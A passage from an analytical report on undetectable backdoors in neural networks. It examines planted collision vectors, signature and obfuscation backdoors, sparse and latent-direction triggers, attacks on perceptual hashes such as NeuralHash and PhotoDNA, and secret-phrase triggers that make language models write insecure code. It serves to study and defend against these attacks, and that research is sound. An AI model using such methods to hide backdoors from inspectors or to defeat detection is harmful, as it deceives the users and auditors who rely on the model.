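- The first picks the shortest column of the matrix, which amounts to changing one input by 1.
- The second is the online algorithm that adds or subtracts one column at a time. They ran it 100 times with the columns in different orders and kept the best result.
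- The third is kernel rounding, reduced to keeping only the sign of each entry. They again kept the best of 100 runs.

Smaller values are better in the table of results.

| Outputs | Planted vector | Shortest column | Online algorithm | Kernel rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

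The paper labels these values as lengths of the output vector, but they are too small to be plain lengths. A column of 10 Gaussian numbers has a length of about 3, and the shortest of 100 columns is usually around 1.5, ten times the value in the table. The online algorithm tends towards a length of 0.63m, or about 6 for 10 outputs, and the best of 100 runs might reach 3, a hundred times the value in the table. Both table values fit if each length was divided by √n and by the length of the list x, so they measure how far the output moves relative to the size of the change in the input. On this scale, the planted values correspond to a κ of about 10⁻⁹.

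From these results, Bogdanov and colleagues estimate the strength at roughly 1/κ, or a billion. Dividing the best search result by the planted value gives 200 to 400 million. They restricted the searches to small entries, but expect that allowing entries up to B would help an outsider by at most a factor of B. Even a factor of 255 would leave the trainer with an advantage of about a million.

The fourth algorithm was LLL, which is the only one of the four that could benefit from a very small κ. For it, they combined the two requirements on x into a single score,

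‖x‖² + ‖Ax‖²/(κ²n),

which is low only if both x and Ax are short. With 100 inputs, 30 outputs and κ at 10⁻⁹, the planted vector scores at most 130, while a random list of signs scores around 3 × 10¹⁹. LLL must find the planted vector if no competitor comes within a factor of 2^((n−1)/2), which is about 24 million for 50 inputs.

Such attacks depend on the planted vector having whole-number entries. *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace* (2021) explains that lattice reduction works on a hidden vector only if its entries are discrete or extremely close to discrete. The search tests met this condition, because the matrix sends some vector exactly to zero, and that vector's entries differ from those of z by only a few parts in 10 billion. Raising κ moves that vector's entries further from whole numbers, which protects the secret.

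The LLL runs used at most 50 inputs, half as many as in the table. If the limit on κ from those runs, 10^(−m/3), also held for 100 inputs and 30 outputs, it would be 10⁻¹⁰, only ten times smaller than the κ in the other tests. That margin is thin for a claim of a billionfold advantage, especially against lattice algorithms stronger than LLL.

### Strength and undetectability at the same time

The proof of undetectability requires κ to be at least about 2^(−n/m). For these matrices, that is 0.001 with 10 outputs, 0.03 with 20 and 0.1 with 30, so the proof doesn't cover a κ of 10⁻⁹.

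The three algorithms in the table don't depend much on κ, so the search results can be compared with a vector planted at the permitted level. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's measurements. The first uses the table's relative scale, on which the online algorithm is the outsider's best. The second uses only the output distance, as in the definition of strength, and on that measure the outsider does best with the shortest column.

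| Outputs | Lead in the tests, κ ≈ 10⁻⁹ | Lead at κ = 2^(−n/m), relative scale | Lead at κ = 2^(−n/m), output distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 million | 170 | 80 |
| 20 | 350 million | 11 | 4 |
| 30 | 400 million | 4 | 1.1 |

With 30 outputs, the advantage almost disappears. The true figures are probably even lower, because the proof requires κ to exceed 2^(−n/m) by some constant factor, and because a determined outsider would try more than three simple algorithms. At these sizes, a trainer can give a model either the very large measured strength or the proven undetectability, but not both.

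Bogdanov and colleagues likewise explain that the strength measured in their experiments exceeds their theorem's prediction because κ was too small for planted and honest models to remain statistically indistinguishable. If their conjecture about efficient tests is right, a trainer could still use the smaller κ in practice. They say that the theorem is fairly tight, although they first suggest that the experiments show it to be conservative.

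### What larger tests would show

A κ of 10⁻⁹ reaches the permitted level at about 30 inputs per output, so the matrix with 30 outputs would have needed 900 inputs instead of 100. But 30 outputs are too few to test hardness convincingly, because short vectors are easy to find in the corresponding 30-dimensional lattices.

A matrix with 9,000 inputs and 300 outputs would be a better test. It has 2.7 million entries, so a laptop could store it at high precision. At the permitted κ, the sum-of-squares test would have an advantage of only about 5%. The planted vector would move the output by about a millionth, while the shortest column would move it by about 15. If the best available lattice algorithms, using whole numbers up to 255, found no vector that moved the output by anywhere near as little as a millionth, the test would show a very strong backdoor at a κ for which the proof of undetectability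 also holds. If they found one, the trainer would need a larger layer to keep the advantage.

Running the same attacks on layers with 100, 200 and 300 outputs, always with 30 inputs per output, would also show how quickly the outsider's work grows. A trainer would need to know this to choose a safe size. In the worst case, the guarantee weakens with depth, and attacks on complete networks would show how much of that weakening an outsider can exploit. This matters most for layers like the one with 30,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, where the guarantee stops holding at the third layer.

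## What can the holder do with the secret, and what does using it reveal?

In the worked example with four inputs, the trainer turned (3, 5, 2, 7) into (4, 4, 1, 8) by adding z. Subtracting z works equally well, because it moves the first-layer output by the same small amount in the opposite direction. Multiples of z also work, but they move the output proportionally further. In the earlier example of a layer with 9,000 inputs and 300 outputs, adding z moves the output by about a millionth, so adding 50z moves it by about 50 millionths.

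If every pixel of a greyscale picture lies between 50 and 205, the trainer can add or subtract z up to 50 times without leaving the permitted range. This gives 100 other pictures that collide with the original and with one another.

### A fixed pattern of noise

Adding z to a picture looks like adding static. Some pixels become lighter and others darker, all by the same amount and in the same pattern for every picture. The trainer therefore can't make a photograph of one face match a chosen photograph of another, because the difference between two photographs is practically never a multiple of z. If a model took text as a list of word numbers, adding z would replace every word with one of its neighbours on the list and produce gibberish.

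A trainer might prefer a z that depicts something, such as a logo, but outsiders could then guess it. Someone who guessed half its signs could check them by multiplying each row of the matrix by that half alone. In a planted matrix, these products have half the variance they would have in an unplanted one, a drop that would almost never occur by chance with 300 rows. Planting several random vectors would give the trainer more patterns, but they would all still be noise, and each would add to the shortfall in the sum of squares. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could plant a stronger form of control.

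### When a collision is an error

Bogdanov and colleagues write that an attacker could use collisions to create false negatives or plant false positives in sensitive systems, but they don't work through an example. A critic can reply that a good model should give a picture and a slightly noisy copy nearly the same output. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, counts minor noise among the changes that leave an image the same to a human viewer, and by that standard a model that separated x from x + z would be faulty.

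Earlier research on invariance used human judgment to settle such questions. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* calls a change *semantic* if it changes the label a human judge would give, and *nuisance* if it doesn't. A collision is an error only if the change is semantic. Tramèr and colleagues add that the judge must still recognise something in the altered picture, and that the change must stay within a set size. Without the size limit, any ordinary mistake would count, since a "3" that the model misreads as an "8" collides with every real "8".

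The backdoor's collisions on photographs generally fail this test. Adding a small multiple of z to a picture of an ankle boot leaves the boot recognizable, and adding a large one hides it under static. Neither is at all likely to make it look like a sandal. Changing what a picture shows takes an alteration designed for that picture. Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that moved each handwritten digit towards the closest example of a different digit. At the largest size of alteration they allowed, human judges agreed on a new label for only 37% of the results, compared with 88% of the alterations made by hand.

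Human judgment is hard to include in a mathematical definition. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure that always agreed with human labels would be as hard as building a perfect classifier. In their 2025 paper on random matrices, Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a function that would turn differences in meaning into numerical distances, with their compressing function for images then applied to the result. They built only the compressing function.

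The critic's reply is weaker when the inputs aren't pictures. Suppose a company stores the embedding of a table of stock counts and later recomputes it to check that nobody has changed the table. The trainer can change every count by 50 and still pass the check. A program that deletes duplicate tables might also discard the altered table as a copy. The trainer can't choose which counts rise and which fall, except by switching the direction of every change at once, so the backdoor is more useful for sabotage than for hiding the theft of particular items.

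### What outsiders can do without the secret

Outsiders can already produce collisions between different-looking pictures of their choice. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* describes an attack on image classifiers that combines the appearance of one picture with the outputs of another. The outputs for all 1,000 categories matched exactly in a specially built network and approximately in a standard one.

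A variant of kernel rounding has a similar effect on the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, although neither of their papers describes it. Suppose an outsider wants a picture of Alice to match a picture of Bob. The outsider subtracts Alice's picture from Bob's and splits the result into a part that the first layer sends to zero and a part at right angles to it. Adding only the second part to Alice's picture gives it exactly Bob's first-layer output. The outsider then rounds the pixels to whole numbers.

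When the layer has 30 inputs per output, the added part contains about a thirtieth of the squared difference. If the two pictures differ by 80 grey levels at a typical pixel, Alice's picture changes by about 15 levels per pixel and remains recognisable. Very dark or bright pixels need enough room for the change, as they do for the trainer. After rounding, the first-layer outputs of Alice's altered picture and the other picture are still about 280 times closer together than those of the two originals. A face-recognition system would probably accept the match unless the later layers severely distorted distances.

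With 9,000 inputs and 300 outputs, rounding leaves the outsider with a distance of about 470, compared with a millionth for the trainer. The outsider's pairs are still more useful for impersonation. The trainer's extra closeness matters mainly to a system that treats nearly identical outputs as proof of identical inputs, as the company with the stock table does.

### Perceptual hashes

Online services already rely on comparisons of this kind to recognise known images of child sexual abuse without storing the images. They compare *perceptual hashes*, which are short codes computed from images. Images that look alike should have the same or similar codes.

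In 2021 Apple proposed checking photographs on users' own devices with NeuralHash, a perceptual hash computed by a neural network. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that researchers soon made different-looking images with the same hash, so a sender could incriminate someone with an innocent picture. Struppek and colleagues forced matches with imperceptible changes to images. Apple withdrew the proposal after criticism over privacy and security, but the software remains on its devices.

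Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later showed that NeuralHash can fail without tampering. They found several pairs of different face photographs with identical codes after about 65,000 evaluations. If the 96-bit codes behaved like random numbers, finding one pair would take about 280 trillion evaluations. Apple told them it had reproduced all their results.

Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which more than 150 organisations use, is also easy to attack. Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, produced exact matches within seconds or minutes on a laptop, with success rates at or near 100%. Earlier attacks had taken hours on parallel machines and reached only approximate matches. Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms*, searched automatically for programs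 that attack perceptual hashes.

Many of these attacks produce what *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) calls a *targeted second preimage*. The attacker changes a harmless image slightly until its code matches that of a chosen harmful image. The holder of z can't do this with the secret. They could try to get x + z onto a list of banned images so that the system would also block x, but a reviewer who agreed to ban x + z would probably have agreed to ban x too. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends human review as a safeguard against hash collisions. Review works when the two images look different, because the reviewer can see that the match is false.

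### Using the secret gives it away

Anyone who sees an input and its partner can recover z from their difference. In the four-entry example, (4, 4, 1, 8) minus (3, 5, 2, 7) is (1, −1, −1, 1), which is z. If the trainer used a multiple of z, every entry of the difference has the same size, and dividing by that size gives z. The observer can then make collisions for every input, just as the trainer can.

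The observer also has evidence of tampering. If the layer compresses strongly and the hardness assumption holds, nobody could have found such a vector in an honestly generated matrix. The proof that the planting is undetectable applies only to people who haven't seen z.

Keeping the originals private gives limited protection, because every altered picture carries the same pattern. Suppose the trainer always adds 10z, and software can estimate each original pixel from its neighbours to within about 10 grey levels. By a rough calculation, averaging the differences between the altered pixels and these estimates over 25 pictures would reveal the signs of nearly all of z's entries. The matrix would help recover the rest, since every row's product with z must be almost zero. The trainer can't hide the pattern under extra random noise, because that noise would change the output far more than z does.

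The secret is therefore best used once, or where nobody else can inspect its use. But Vaikuntanathan and colleagues explain that backdoors based on digital signatures can survive repeated use, because seeing old signatures doesn't help anyone forge a new one.

### Proving who trained a model

Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest an honest use for the secret. Suppose a company plants z in its model, and a rival later offers a copy as its own work. The company gives z to a verifier, who runs the rival's model on a list of zeros and on z. If the two outputs are close enough, the verifier accepts the company's claim. The verifier doesn't need to see the weights. If the model accepts only valid pictures, a plain grey picture can replace the zeros, and the same picture with z added can replace z.

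The company always passes this check on an unaltered copy. Under the hardness assumption, someone who has the model but not z has only a negligible chance of passing. The threshold must be one that only the company can meet. For the layer with 9,000 inputs and 300 outputs, 0.001 might work, unless better lattice attacks can reach it. For the Fashion-MNIST layer, where changing one pixel gives a closer match than adding z, a verifier would at least have to accept only lists of +1s and −1s, and even then the margin would be small.

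The check works only once, because the verifier learns z and could then pose as the trainer to someone else. The rival also learns z if the verifier sends the two inputs to a service the rival runs.

The company could use the secret more than once by giving a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company would prove that it knows a list of signs for which the model's output is within the threshold of its output for zeros.

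In one common design, the company sends a sealed, scrambled record of the calculation. The verifier picks one of two checks at random, and the company unseals only the parts that check requires, which reveal nothing about z. A cheat can prepare a record that passes either check but not both, so they fail each round half the time. Their chance of passing 40 rounds is below one in a trillion. The verifier has to make fresh random choices for each proof, or a cheat could replay an earlier one.

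Zero-knowledge proofs are slow in general, but Bogdanov and colleagues expect this one to be practical because it only involves running the model on two inputs. They don't report building it. The verifier would also need the model's weights, or some other way to confirm that the proof is about that model, because sending z to the rival's service would reveal z.

Both versions prove only that someone knows a secret about the first layer, not who trained the later layers. If another company copied the first layer and trained the rest on its own data, the original company's z would still pass, as long as the new layers didn't stretch distances too much. This would help the original company trace modified copies of its model, but it would also let the company claim work it hadn't done. Knowing z also doesn't prove who the holder is, because they may have bought or stolen it.

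The guarantee also applies only to the exact model the trainer released, and a thief who has the weights can change them. In an attack that isn't in the paper, the thief picks a new list of signs and applies the trainer's correction to every row of the stolen matrix, which makes each row's product with the new list almost zero. With 9,000 inputs, this changes each weight by about 0.01 and the first-layer output for a typical picture by about 1%.

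The thief can now pass the check on the altered copy, but the company probably can't, because the correction changes the original secret's products and raises the distance for z from about a millionth to around 10. On the company's own copy, the company passes and the thief fails. So the verifier would need separate evidence of which copy came first, such as a dated record of the original weights.

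## Do other kinds of backdoor give their makers exclusive power?

Most research on backdoors concerns label flips, in which the holder of a secret key slightly alters an input so that the classifier gives it a different label. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which the company that trained a bank's loan classifier secretly sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service. The company tells them which minor details to change, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that the classifier approves the loan.

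Applicants will pay for this service only if they can't find such changes themselves. The company would also lose business if customers could learn the method by comparing an application before and after the change. Hiding the backdoor from the bank doesn't necessarily prevent either problem. Goldwasser and colleagues built one backdoor that is impossible to copy, although it is visible in the weights. They also built one that can't be seen in the weights, but outsiders can easily find changes that work better than the ones it produces.

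### A signature hidden in the input

One simple backdoor design gives its maker no exclusive power. The trainer divides the input numbers into groups and secretly picks "odd" or "even" for each group. A small circuit added to the network counts the non-negative numbers in every group. If all the counts match the trainer's choices, the circuit overrides the classifier and outputs the label given by the sign of one particular input number. With 100 groups, an ordinary input has about a 10⁻³⁰ chance of matching. The trainer can make any input match by changing at most 100 signs, plus one more to set the label. Anyone who reads the weights can do the same, because the trainer's choices are part of the circuit.

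A *digital signature* removes this weakness by using two keys. The secret signing key produces a signature for any message. The public verification key lets anyone check a signature but doesn't help them produce one. The network contains only the verification key, and it treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the network outputs the label the message specifies, and otherwise it runs the original classifier. To get a loan approved, the company signs the application and writes the signature into the least important digits of the application's data.

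Someone who can only submit inputs will never notice the difference, because they would have to guess a valid signature. Someone who can read the weights may well find the circuit that checks signatures, so this backdoor is undetectable only to people limited to queries. Goldwasser and colleagues show that four layers are enough to check certain lattice-based signatures, which might make the circuit look more like an ordinary network, but they don't prove that it would go unnoticed.

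Finding the circuit doesn't help an outsider use it. If nobody can forge signatures, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the altered and original classifiers disagree, even with a complete description of the model. Secure signature schemes exist if one-way functions do, so the construction needs only the existence of one-way functions, the most basic assumption in cryptography.

### Learning nothing from examples

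The holder of a signing key, unlike the holder of the backdoor vector z, can use the key repeatedly without revealing it. Each signature is valid for only one message, and the standard definition of security requires that a forger be unable to sign a new message even after seeing signatures on many messages of their choice. A bank clerk who collected a thousand doctored applications would therefore still be unable to doctor another.

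Goldwasser and colleagues call this property *non-replicability* and define it by comparing two attackers. Both have the model, but one can also ask the key's holder to alter as many inputs as an efficient algorithm has time to request. Each attacker tries to produce a pair of nearby inputs with different labels, without reusing any altered input it has received. The backdoor is non-replicable if seeing altered inputs raises the chance of success by at most a negligible amount.

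(As printed, the definition for classifiers bars the received inputs only from second place in the pair. An attacker could therefore hand in an altered input and its original in reverse order. Barring received inputs from both places closes the gap, and the proof still works.)

The proof shows how the attacker without examples can do as well as the one with them. They generate their own pair of keys, put the verification key into their copy of the model, and run the other attacker's program on that copy. Whenever the program needs an altered input, they can supply one because they hold the signing key. The program can't forge a new signature, so any pair of inputs it returns must exploit an ordinary weakness of the original classifier and therefore works on the real model too.

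In the MIT lecture notes, Choi and Wu give a stricter definition, under which nobody who has only the model can find any nearby input with a different label. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such a requirement may be impossible to meet, because a classifier may have adversarial examples that the trainer didn't plant. Their own definition requires only that the trainer's examples don't help anyone find more.

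### What outsiders can do anyway

A non-replicable backdoor can therefore leave outsiders able to find adversarial inputs by other means. If the classifier is an ordinary neural network, an applicant who has the weights can follow the gradient, as in the panda example, without using the signature circuit.

The key's holder keeps some advantages. The signature always works, on any input, and produces whichever label the holder wants. It also requires a much smaller change, according to Goldwasser and colleagues, who estimate that a natural adversarial example needs a change of around √d for an input of d numbers. The holder changes only about d^ε of those numbers, where ε can be any small positive constant.

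The √d figure comes from a theorem about high-dimensional spaces, which Choi and Wu explain for inputs of random bits. If an input has 10,000 bits and the classifier is wrong on 1% of all possible inputs, their formula implies that nearly 99% of inputs lie within 300 bit flips of an error. But the theorem gives only an upper bound on the distance to an error. Errors may be much closer, so the theorem doesn't show that outsiders need larger changes than the holder does.

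The difference is also small at realistic sizes. For a colour picture made of 150,528 numbers, √d is about 388. Writing a 512-bit signature, a common length, changes 256 bits on average, since the other half already match.

The signature backdoor would give its maker exclusive power over a classifier that otherwise had no adversarial examples. With the backdoor, every input would have an adversarial example, but nobody without the key could find one. Goldwasser and colleagues use this case to argue that undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to certifying that a model is robust. Better defences against ordinary attacks would make the key more valuable, because outsiders rely on those attacks.

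### Striped random weights

The second construction hides its backdoor from people who can read the weights. It applies to *random Fourier features*, a method that passes the input through a frozen layer of Gaussian weights and takes the cosine of each result. Training sets only the final layer, which adds up the cosines with suitable weights and reports whether the total is positive or negative. Each feature has the form

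cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where g is a row of random weights, x is the input and b is a random shift. The expression g·x + b counts turns around a circle, so adding a whole number to it changes nothing, while adding half a turn reverses the sign of the cosine.

The trainer picks a secret key s and draws the rows so that each product g·s is close to a whole number plus one half. The rows then lie in thin parallel stripes, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". Adding s to any input reverses the sign of every feature, so the total also changes sign and the label flips. For example, a feature at 0.1 turns has the value 0.81. If g·s is 3.5, adding s moves it to 3.6 turns, where its value is −0.81.

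In Choi and Wu's variant, the products are close to whole numbers, so adding the key moves the example feature to 3.1 turns, where its value is still 0.81. The key therefore produces a collision instead of a label flip, much like the backdoor vector in the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues.

Telling striped rows from ordinary Gaussian ones is the continuous version of learning with errors. So if lattice problems are hard, no efficient test can find the backdoor, even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers the trainer claims to have used. An exhaustive search could find it, so the guarantee is computational, whereas Bogdanov and colleagues give a statistical one. The backdoor is also easy to replicate, because the holder always adds the same key and a single example reveals it.

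Goldwasser and colleagues didn't analyse whether outsiders could do as well as the trainer without the key. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, an efficient outsider can find stronger adversarial examples than the trainer's, so the backdoor's strength is less than one. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation.

A short calculation suggests why. An outsider can look for a change v whose product with every row is exactly one half, which would also reverse every feature. If there are fewer features than inputs, these linear equations have many solutions. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 features, the shortest solution has a length of about 0.17. The trainer's key has to be much longer, because a short key would make the stripes wide enough to notice. For a key that changes 100 inputs, the hardness result requires a length of about 10, ignoring constant factors. The outsider's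 change is about 60 times smaller, and it also works on every input.

When there are more features than inputs, the equations usually have no solution. But moving the input half a unit in almost any direction shifts a typical feature by about half a turn, so an outsider who tries a few random moves will probably change the label.

The variant with collisions is just as weak when there are fewer features than inputs, because an outsider can solve for a change whose product with every row is zero. Bogdanov and colleagues require whole-number inputs, which rule out such shortcuts, so their trainer keeps an advantage that the trainer of a random-feature model doesn't have.

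### Hidden is not the same as exclusive

The two constructions show that being undetectable and giving exclusive power are separate properties. A bank's engineers could find the signature circuit but still couldn't forge a signature. They couldn't find the stripes, but they could flip labels more easily than the trainer could.

If a backdoor is undetectable, any efficient search outsiders run for adversarial inputs must succeed about equally often on backdoored and honest models. Otherwise, as with collisions, running the search would be a way to detect the backdoor.

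Whether the trainer's power is exclusive depends on how easy honest models are to attack. Honest random-feature models are easy to attack, so a secret key gives their trainer little extra power. But honest models like those Bogdanov and colleagues study contain collisions that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can find, so a trainer who knows one has an advantage that outsiders can't get.

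### Scrambling the whole network

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could be both non-replicable and undetectable to someone who reads the weights. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) answered yes, under strong conditions, in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*.

Kalavasis and colleagues use *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling programs. If two programs of the same length give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their scrambled versions apart. Kalavasis and colleagues convert a neural network into a circuit of yes-or-no operations, scramble the circuit, and convert the result back into a network. A trainer can hide a backdoor in the scrambled network, and whoever holds the key can then get any label by changing the least significant digits of an input. The proof assumes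 that this kind of obfuscation and one-way functions exist.

Scrambling (obfuscating) a model can hide a backdoor only if honest trainers scramble their models too. Otherwise, a scrambled network would stand out whether or not it had a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues had doubted that obfuscation alone could make a backdoor undetectable. Kalavasis and colleagues address this problem by assuming that honest models are scrambled as well. They argue that companies have reasons to do this anyway, because a model's weights can reveal trade secrets and training data.

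Nobody is likely to use the construction soon. Its creators call it purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the known obfuscation methods as far from practical, and they consider the honest models in this setting less natural than their own.

Scrambling doesn't remove a model's ordinary weaknesses. The scrambled network gives the same outputs as the trainer's original, so any attack that needs only queries works equally well on both. As with the signature backdoor, outsiders learn nothing from the holder's examples but may still find adversarial inputs without them.

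### Sparse secrets in pre-trained classifiers

Two papers from 2026 plant backdoors in the kinds of image classifier that people use in practice. Both build on a third construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, for networks with a single layer of random weights. In that construction, the weights vary slightly more along a secret direction than along others. The direction is *sparse*, meaning that it involves only a few of the numbers in an input, and adding it to an input changes the output.

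Detecting such a direction is called *sparse PCA*, after principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most. The belief that it is hard rests on the *planted clique* problem. In one example, a network has a million points, and each pair is linked with probability one half. Someone then secretly chooses 500 points and links all of them to one another. Groups of more than about 40 mutually linked points almost never arise by chance, so an exhaustive search would find the hidden group. But no efficient method is known when the group is smaller than the square root of the number of points, which here is 1,000.

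In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add sparse secrets to the final layers of classifiers that somebody else has trained. They first compute a *trigger*, a fixed pattern that changes each pixel by at most 24 of the 255 brightness levels. Adding the trigger to any picture shifts the network's internal representation of it along the secret direction. The altered layers amplify this shift and steer it towards a class the attacker has chosen. Random noise added to the same weights hides the changes.

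The experiments covered three network designs and three sets of pictures, with ten runs for each combination. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the trigger succeeded on 93.5% to 99.6% of pictures, depending on the design. On a set of traffic signs, average success was 61% to 75% and varied widely between runs. The same triggers succeeded on 0.3% to 28.6% of pictures when the classifier had no backdoor, so most of their effect came from the altered weights.

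Three existing detection programs had an average advantage of 0.12. The highest advantage was 0.5, which one program reached on two of the nine combinations.

The proof of undetectability compares the backdoored classifier with a version of the original that has the same noise but no secret direction. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that no normal training process produces such noisy weights. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the noise doesn't change what the classifier does, so a sound detector would have to pass the noisy version as clean. But a buyer could reject every model that seems to have the noise and lose few good ones, because honest trainers have little reason to add it.

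The measured accuracies also make the backdoor easier to detect than the theorem suggests. The ResNet-18 design scored 86.8% on CIFAR-10 with the noise alone and 78.3% with the backdoor. Its scores varied from run to run by about 0.6 points without the backdoor and 4.3 points with it. If the scores are normally distributed, a buyer who flagged every model below 85.5% would have an advantage of about 0.9, far above that of the three programs. The buyer would need to know what score to expect, and the test would be much weaker for the vision transformer design, which lost only 0.2 points. These results don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that an efficient test's advantage shrinks as the layers grow, but they show that networks of this size can be too small for the theorem to help the attacker.

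The more important gap for exclusive power is that the theorem covers only detection and doesn't limit the triggers an outsider could compute. The low success rates on clean classifiers don't show such a limit either, because the attacker designed those triggers to work with the secret direction. A fair comparison would let outsiders design their own patterns for the backdoored model and measure how often those patterns worked.

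### Using directions the network already has

Eggen and colleagues instead derive their secret direction from the difference between two classes. A network that can tell deer from horses must represent them differently, so some direction in its internal representation leads from one to the other. They find this direction by fitting a simple classifier to the network's internal values for the two classes, and keep only the direction's largest entries. They then strengthen the network's response along it and compute a trigger that pushes pictures' representations in that direction.

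The experiments covered two network designs and 16 pairs of classes, drawn from CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. On the backdoored classifiers, the triggers moved 85% to 100% of pictures from the original class to the target class. But on classifiers that nobody had altered, the same triggers succeeded on 0% to 96% of pictures, and on more than half in nine of the 16 pairs. Planting the backdoor raised success from 0% to 89% for one pair of blood-cell types, but only from 96% to 100% for one pair of tissue types.

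Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that no practical test could reliably find the backdoor, because training already leaves a network's weights with strong directions of their own. A detection program called Neural Cleanse failed to identify the backdoor in any of the 16 cases.

Their method seems especially unlikely to give its makers exclusive power. They acknowledge that a capable opponent could estimate the secret direction, since it isn't random. The estimate would be rough, because such directions vary with the training run and the sample of pictures. But an outsider who had the finished model and some pictures from both classes could follow the same steps and compute a trigger for it. The strengthened direction would also help the outsider. They don't test this, but they argue that every trained network contains directions that an attacker can exploit without planting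 anything.

Some backdoors don't involve a key. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2023 attack that alters the last layer of a face-recognition network so that two chosen people match each other, or so that one chosen person no longer matches their own photographs. The network remains almost as accurate for everyone else. Either of the two matched people can pass as the other by showing their face, even if they don't know why it works. After choosing the pair, the trainer can't easily take this ability away from them.

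The table compares the backdoors. Efficient tests can read all the weights unless otherwise noted.

| Backdoor | Assumption | What can't detect it | Can outsiders do as well without the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature circuit | One-way functions exist | Efficient tests that only submit inputs | They can't use the circuit, but ordinary adversarial examples remain |
| Striped random features | Lattice problems are hard | Efficient tests | Yes, they can do better |
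| Scrambled network | Obfuscation and one-way functions exist | Efficient tests, if honest models are also scrambled | They can't use the backdoor, but ordinary adversarial examples remain |
| Sparse secret in a pre-trained classifier | Sparse PCA is hard | Efficient tests, compared with a noisy version of the original | Unknown, as the theorem sets no limit |
| Strengthened internal direction | Conjecture only | Nothing proven | Probably, as they can estimate the direction |
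| Planted first-layer vector (collisions) | Lattice problems are hard | Any test, apart from a small advantage | No, if the layer is large and compresses strongly |

### Triggers in language models

A language model's input is text, so a trainer can't hide a signature in the last digits of a pixel. Kalavasis and colleagues extend their construction with *steganography*, which hides a message inside an innocent-looking one. For example, a writer can hide one bit by choosing between "big" and "large". A 512-bit signature would need 512 such choices, which would take a long document. The extension assumes that a suitable way of hiding messages in text is available, as well as the obfuscation required by the original construction.

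Another approach puts cryptography directly into the weights. Eggen and colleagues report that Draguns and others (2024) used specially compiled components to build backdoors into transformers, the standard design for language models. No efficient attacker can set off these backdoors without the trigger, even by studying the weights. But the construction isn't fully undetectable. Like the signature circuit, it is better at stopping outsiders from using the backdoor than at hiding it.

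A one-way function can keep a trigger secret even in a model that anyone can read. Suppose a circuit applies the function to part of the prompt and compares the result with a stored value. An outsider can read the stored value but can't work backwards from it to the trigger. The trigger must also be hard to guess. If it consists of two words from a list of 50,000, there are only 2.5 billion possibilities, and a computer can try them all. Ten random words give about 10⁴⁷ possibilities, which is too many to try. A fixed trigger is still replicable, since anyone who sees it in a prompt can copy it.

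Even a trigger that nobody can recover doesn't necessarily give its owner exclusive power. Suppose a trainer makes a model write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase. Finding a different prompt that produces the same insecure code can be much easier for an outsider than recovering the phrase. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that slight changes to a prompt can already get past the safeguards of popular language models. A cryptographic circuit protects the secret phrase, but it doesn't stop the rest of the model from producing the same code in response to other prompts.

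Recovering the trigger also gives an investigator much stronger evidence of tampering than finding another prompt with the same effect. A meaningless ten-word phrase that reliably makes a model write insecure code is strong evidence because honest training would be very unlikely to produce that behaviour, whereas another prompt might work just as well on an honest model.

Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest pattern that makes an image classifier choose that class, and raises an alarm only if one class needs an unusually small pattern. Even when it raises no alarm, it may have found working patterns that an outsider could use. The triggers that Eggen and colleagues computed often worked on classifiers without a backdoor, so finding a working trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted one.

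## What follows for someone who uses a model trained by others?

The planted first-layer vector puts few users of today's AI systems at risk, because few of those systems keep a random first layer. The systems most at risk are less prominent ones that compress data with a fixed random matrix supplied by someone else. The limits on outside testing affect many more users, because they also apply to other undetectable backdoors.

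### Which systems meet the three conditions

Most image classifiers fail the first condition, since training changes their first layer. The first layer of ResNet-50, a common design, also expands its input, from the 150,528 numbers of a colour picture to 802,816. The last layers compress, usually to one number per label, so the theorem wouldn't limit what outsiders can find even if a trainer froze a planted first layer.

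Transformers generally train their first layers too. A language model starts by looking up a trained list of numbers for each word or word fragment. This lookup doesn't multiply the word's number by fixed weights, so adding z to the input has no counterpart.

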